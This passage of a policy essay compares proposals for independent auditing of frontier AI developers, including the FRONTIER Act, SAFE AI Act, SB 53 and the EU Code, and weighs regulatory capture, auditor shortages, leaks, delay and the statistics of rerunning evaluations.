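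David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The term describes rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. An established company can gain from expensive rules if its rivals find them harder to afford. If outside review costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.4% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $5 billion, and 40% if it is $50 million.

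A size threshold such as the one in the FRONTIER Act addresses most of that worry, since it exempts small companies from permanent review. But it would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model. The waiting period is also hard to explain as an attempt by Anthropic to favour itself, because it would bind whichever companies had the strongest models, and Anthropic is one of them.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October gives Sacks better evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Some state laws would lapse. Developers could pay their own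 evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reads as if Anthropic's business interests had won. The payment clause supports that view. It bans bonuses for good results, but a developer doesn't need to offer one if it can hire someone else the next year. Factories in Gujarat also paid their auditors for the visit rather than for the result.

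Amodei's November plan goes further than the October draft, notably by including the power to block training. That makes it harder to dismiss as self-serving, though the details of a statute would matter more than an essay. Anthropic may well have mixed motives, which is a good reason for Congress to decide for itself who selects and pays the evaluators, since a company has the most reason to soften those clauses. But mixed motives don't justify rejecting outside testing, because it would make Anthropic's estimates easier to challenge.

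### Too few reviewers, leaks and delay

All these plans need people who can test the most advanced models, and there aren't many. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists growing the profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges. It suggests that auditors form consortia, subcontract specialised work and automate what they can. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would likewise let a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. Limiting permanent review to about five companies also keeps demand manageable. The White House deadline makes demand harder to meet because it has six companies hiring auditors in the same month.

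A small market also makes it harder for a verifier to stay independent. A verifier with three of the five largest developers as clients would lose a third of its clients if one left and would have few others to replace it with, whereas an auditor of ordinary companies has thousands of other potential clients.

The government could conduct the reviews itself, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. *Frontier AI Auditing* doubts that most governments can recruit and keep enough experts or move as fast as the companies. But it reports that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The British institute also found that its own token limit had been too low, and published the finding. This record is better evidence of competence and candour than most private evaluators can offer. However, the testing was done by agreement with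 the companies and on a much smaller scale than the bill would require.

A more basic objection is that reviewers would lack methods as well as colleagues. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, says the blueprint's third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that "do not yet exist". It argues that the blueprint presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations, without stating the prerequisites. This criticism is largely right about thresholds, since there is no agreed score at which a model becomes dangerous. It applies less to repeating a developer's test with more attempts and better tools, which evaluators can already do.

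Companies also worry about losing secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator could work out a model's size and architecture from the word probabilities it outputs, misuse a version without safeguards, or carry know-how from one client to another. They think such leaks are unlikely and that ordinary precautions from other industries would help. An evaluator could use the model's internals through a controlled interface without holding a copy. The company could issue accounts that expire automatically, record which files people open, and keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room. In August, attackers stole one of METR's keys, which shows that evaluators are targets and that limiting what a key can open keeps the damage small.

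Even with these precautions, the public would have to trust the reviewer's judgement of secret evidence instead of the developer's. That is an improvement if the developer didn't choose the reviewer, but a doubtful one otherwise.

Delay is the objection that affects companies most directly. Charnock and colleagues concede that longer evaluations take up staff time and can hold up a release. They suggest agreed standards to shorten negotiations and a dedicated member of staff to coordinate each evaluation. Matching evaluators' access to the size of the capability jump would also spare minor updates a long evaluation. Permanent review should reduce delays further, because a verifier that already knows the company and its software doesn't have to start from scratch with every model.

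A law can also take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. If the length of the tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's tests reportedly suggest, it would grow 32-fold in those 18 months. Evaluators would need quite different tests by then, and a bill that fixed today's tests in its text would be out of date before it took effect. The power to revise the tests therefore matters more than the first version.

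### Who would check the numbers

Nuclear regulators accepted companies' best estimates once they had experiments to compare the estimates with and computer codes of their own. Of the American proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the government an equivalent of those codes for AI. Government evaluators would produce their own scores to compare with the developer's, and no developer could replace these evaluators with a more lenient team.

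The EU Code could also produce independent measurements if signatories rarely used its exceptions and gave evaluators more than AL1 access. It is less clear whether the FRONTIER Act would. Its verifiers would have the records and access to rerun tests, but under the July summary they would assess a company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations, which they could do just by reading documents. An earlier federal draft, from June, seems to have been more ambitious. The Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* calls the draft's form of verification an "independent crash test" of the products, as opposed to an audit of whether a laboratory kept its commitments.

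SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly check paperwork, as would the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit. Such checks would expose a developer that promised ten attempts per task and made one, but they can't show whether ten attempts were enough. The White House accord could do slightly more if its auditors test the controls rather than just read about them. A further bill in California, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors inside major AI companies, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

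Rerunning even a small sample of tests would add a good deal if reviewers kept doing it. If a developer runs 20 dangerous-capability evaluations on a model and elicits too little of its capability in three of them, a reviewer who reruns four at random has a 51% chance of including at least one of the three. Over four such models, the chance rises to about 94%. A single review like METR's pilot would therefore miss the problem about half the time, while a permanent one would very probably find it within a year or two. If the developer chooses which four evaluations are rerun, it can leave out all three flawed ones.

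Repeating the reviewers' reruns would also show how far each developer's scores differ from the reviewers'. After a few dozen comparisons, a regulator could tell whether a company's errors went in both directions or nearly always favored the company by understating capability, and could require a safety margin based on that company's history. AI currently lacks this kind of validation data for elicitation.

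None of the proposed designs for permanent review can show whether a given score on a virology test means that a novice could build a weapon. Incident reports, which SB 53 already requires and the FRONTIER Act would extend nationally, provide more direct evidence of harm, but they record only the harms and near misses that somebody noticed. Controlled trials such as the one with 153 novices are more informative, but somebody would have to fund larger ones and repeat them as models improve. Governments paid for much of the reactor research that made realistic estimates credible. The bills now before Congress focus on who should inspect developers, and a programme of such trials would be a separate expense.
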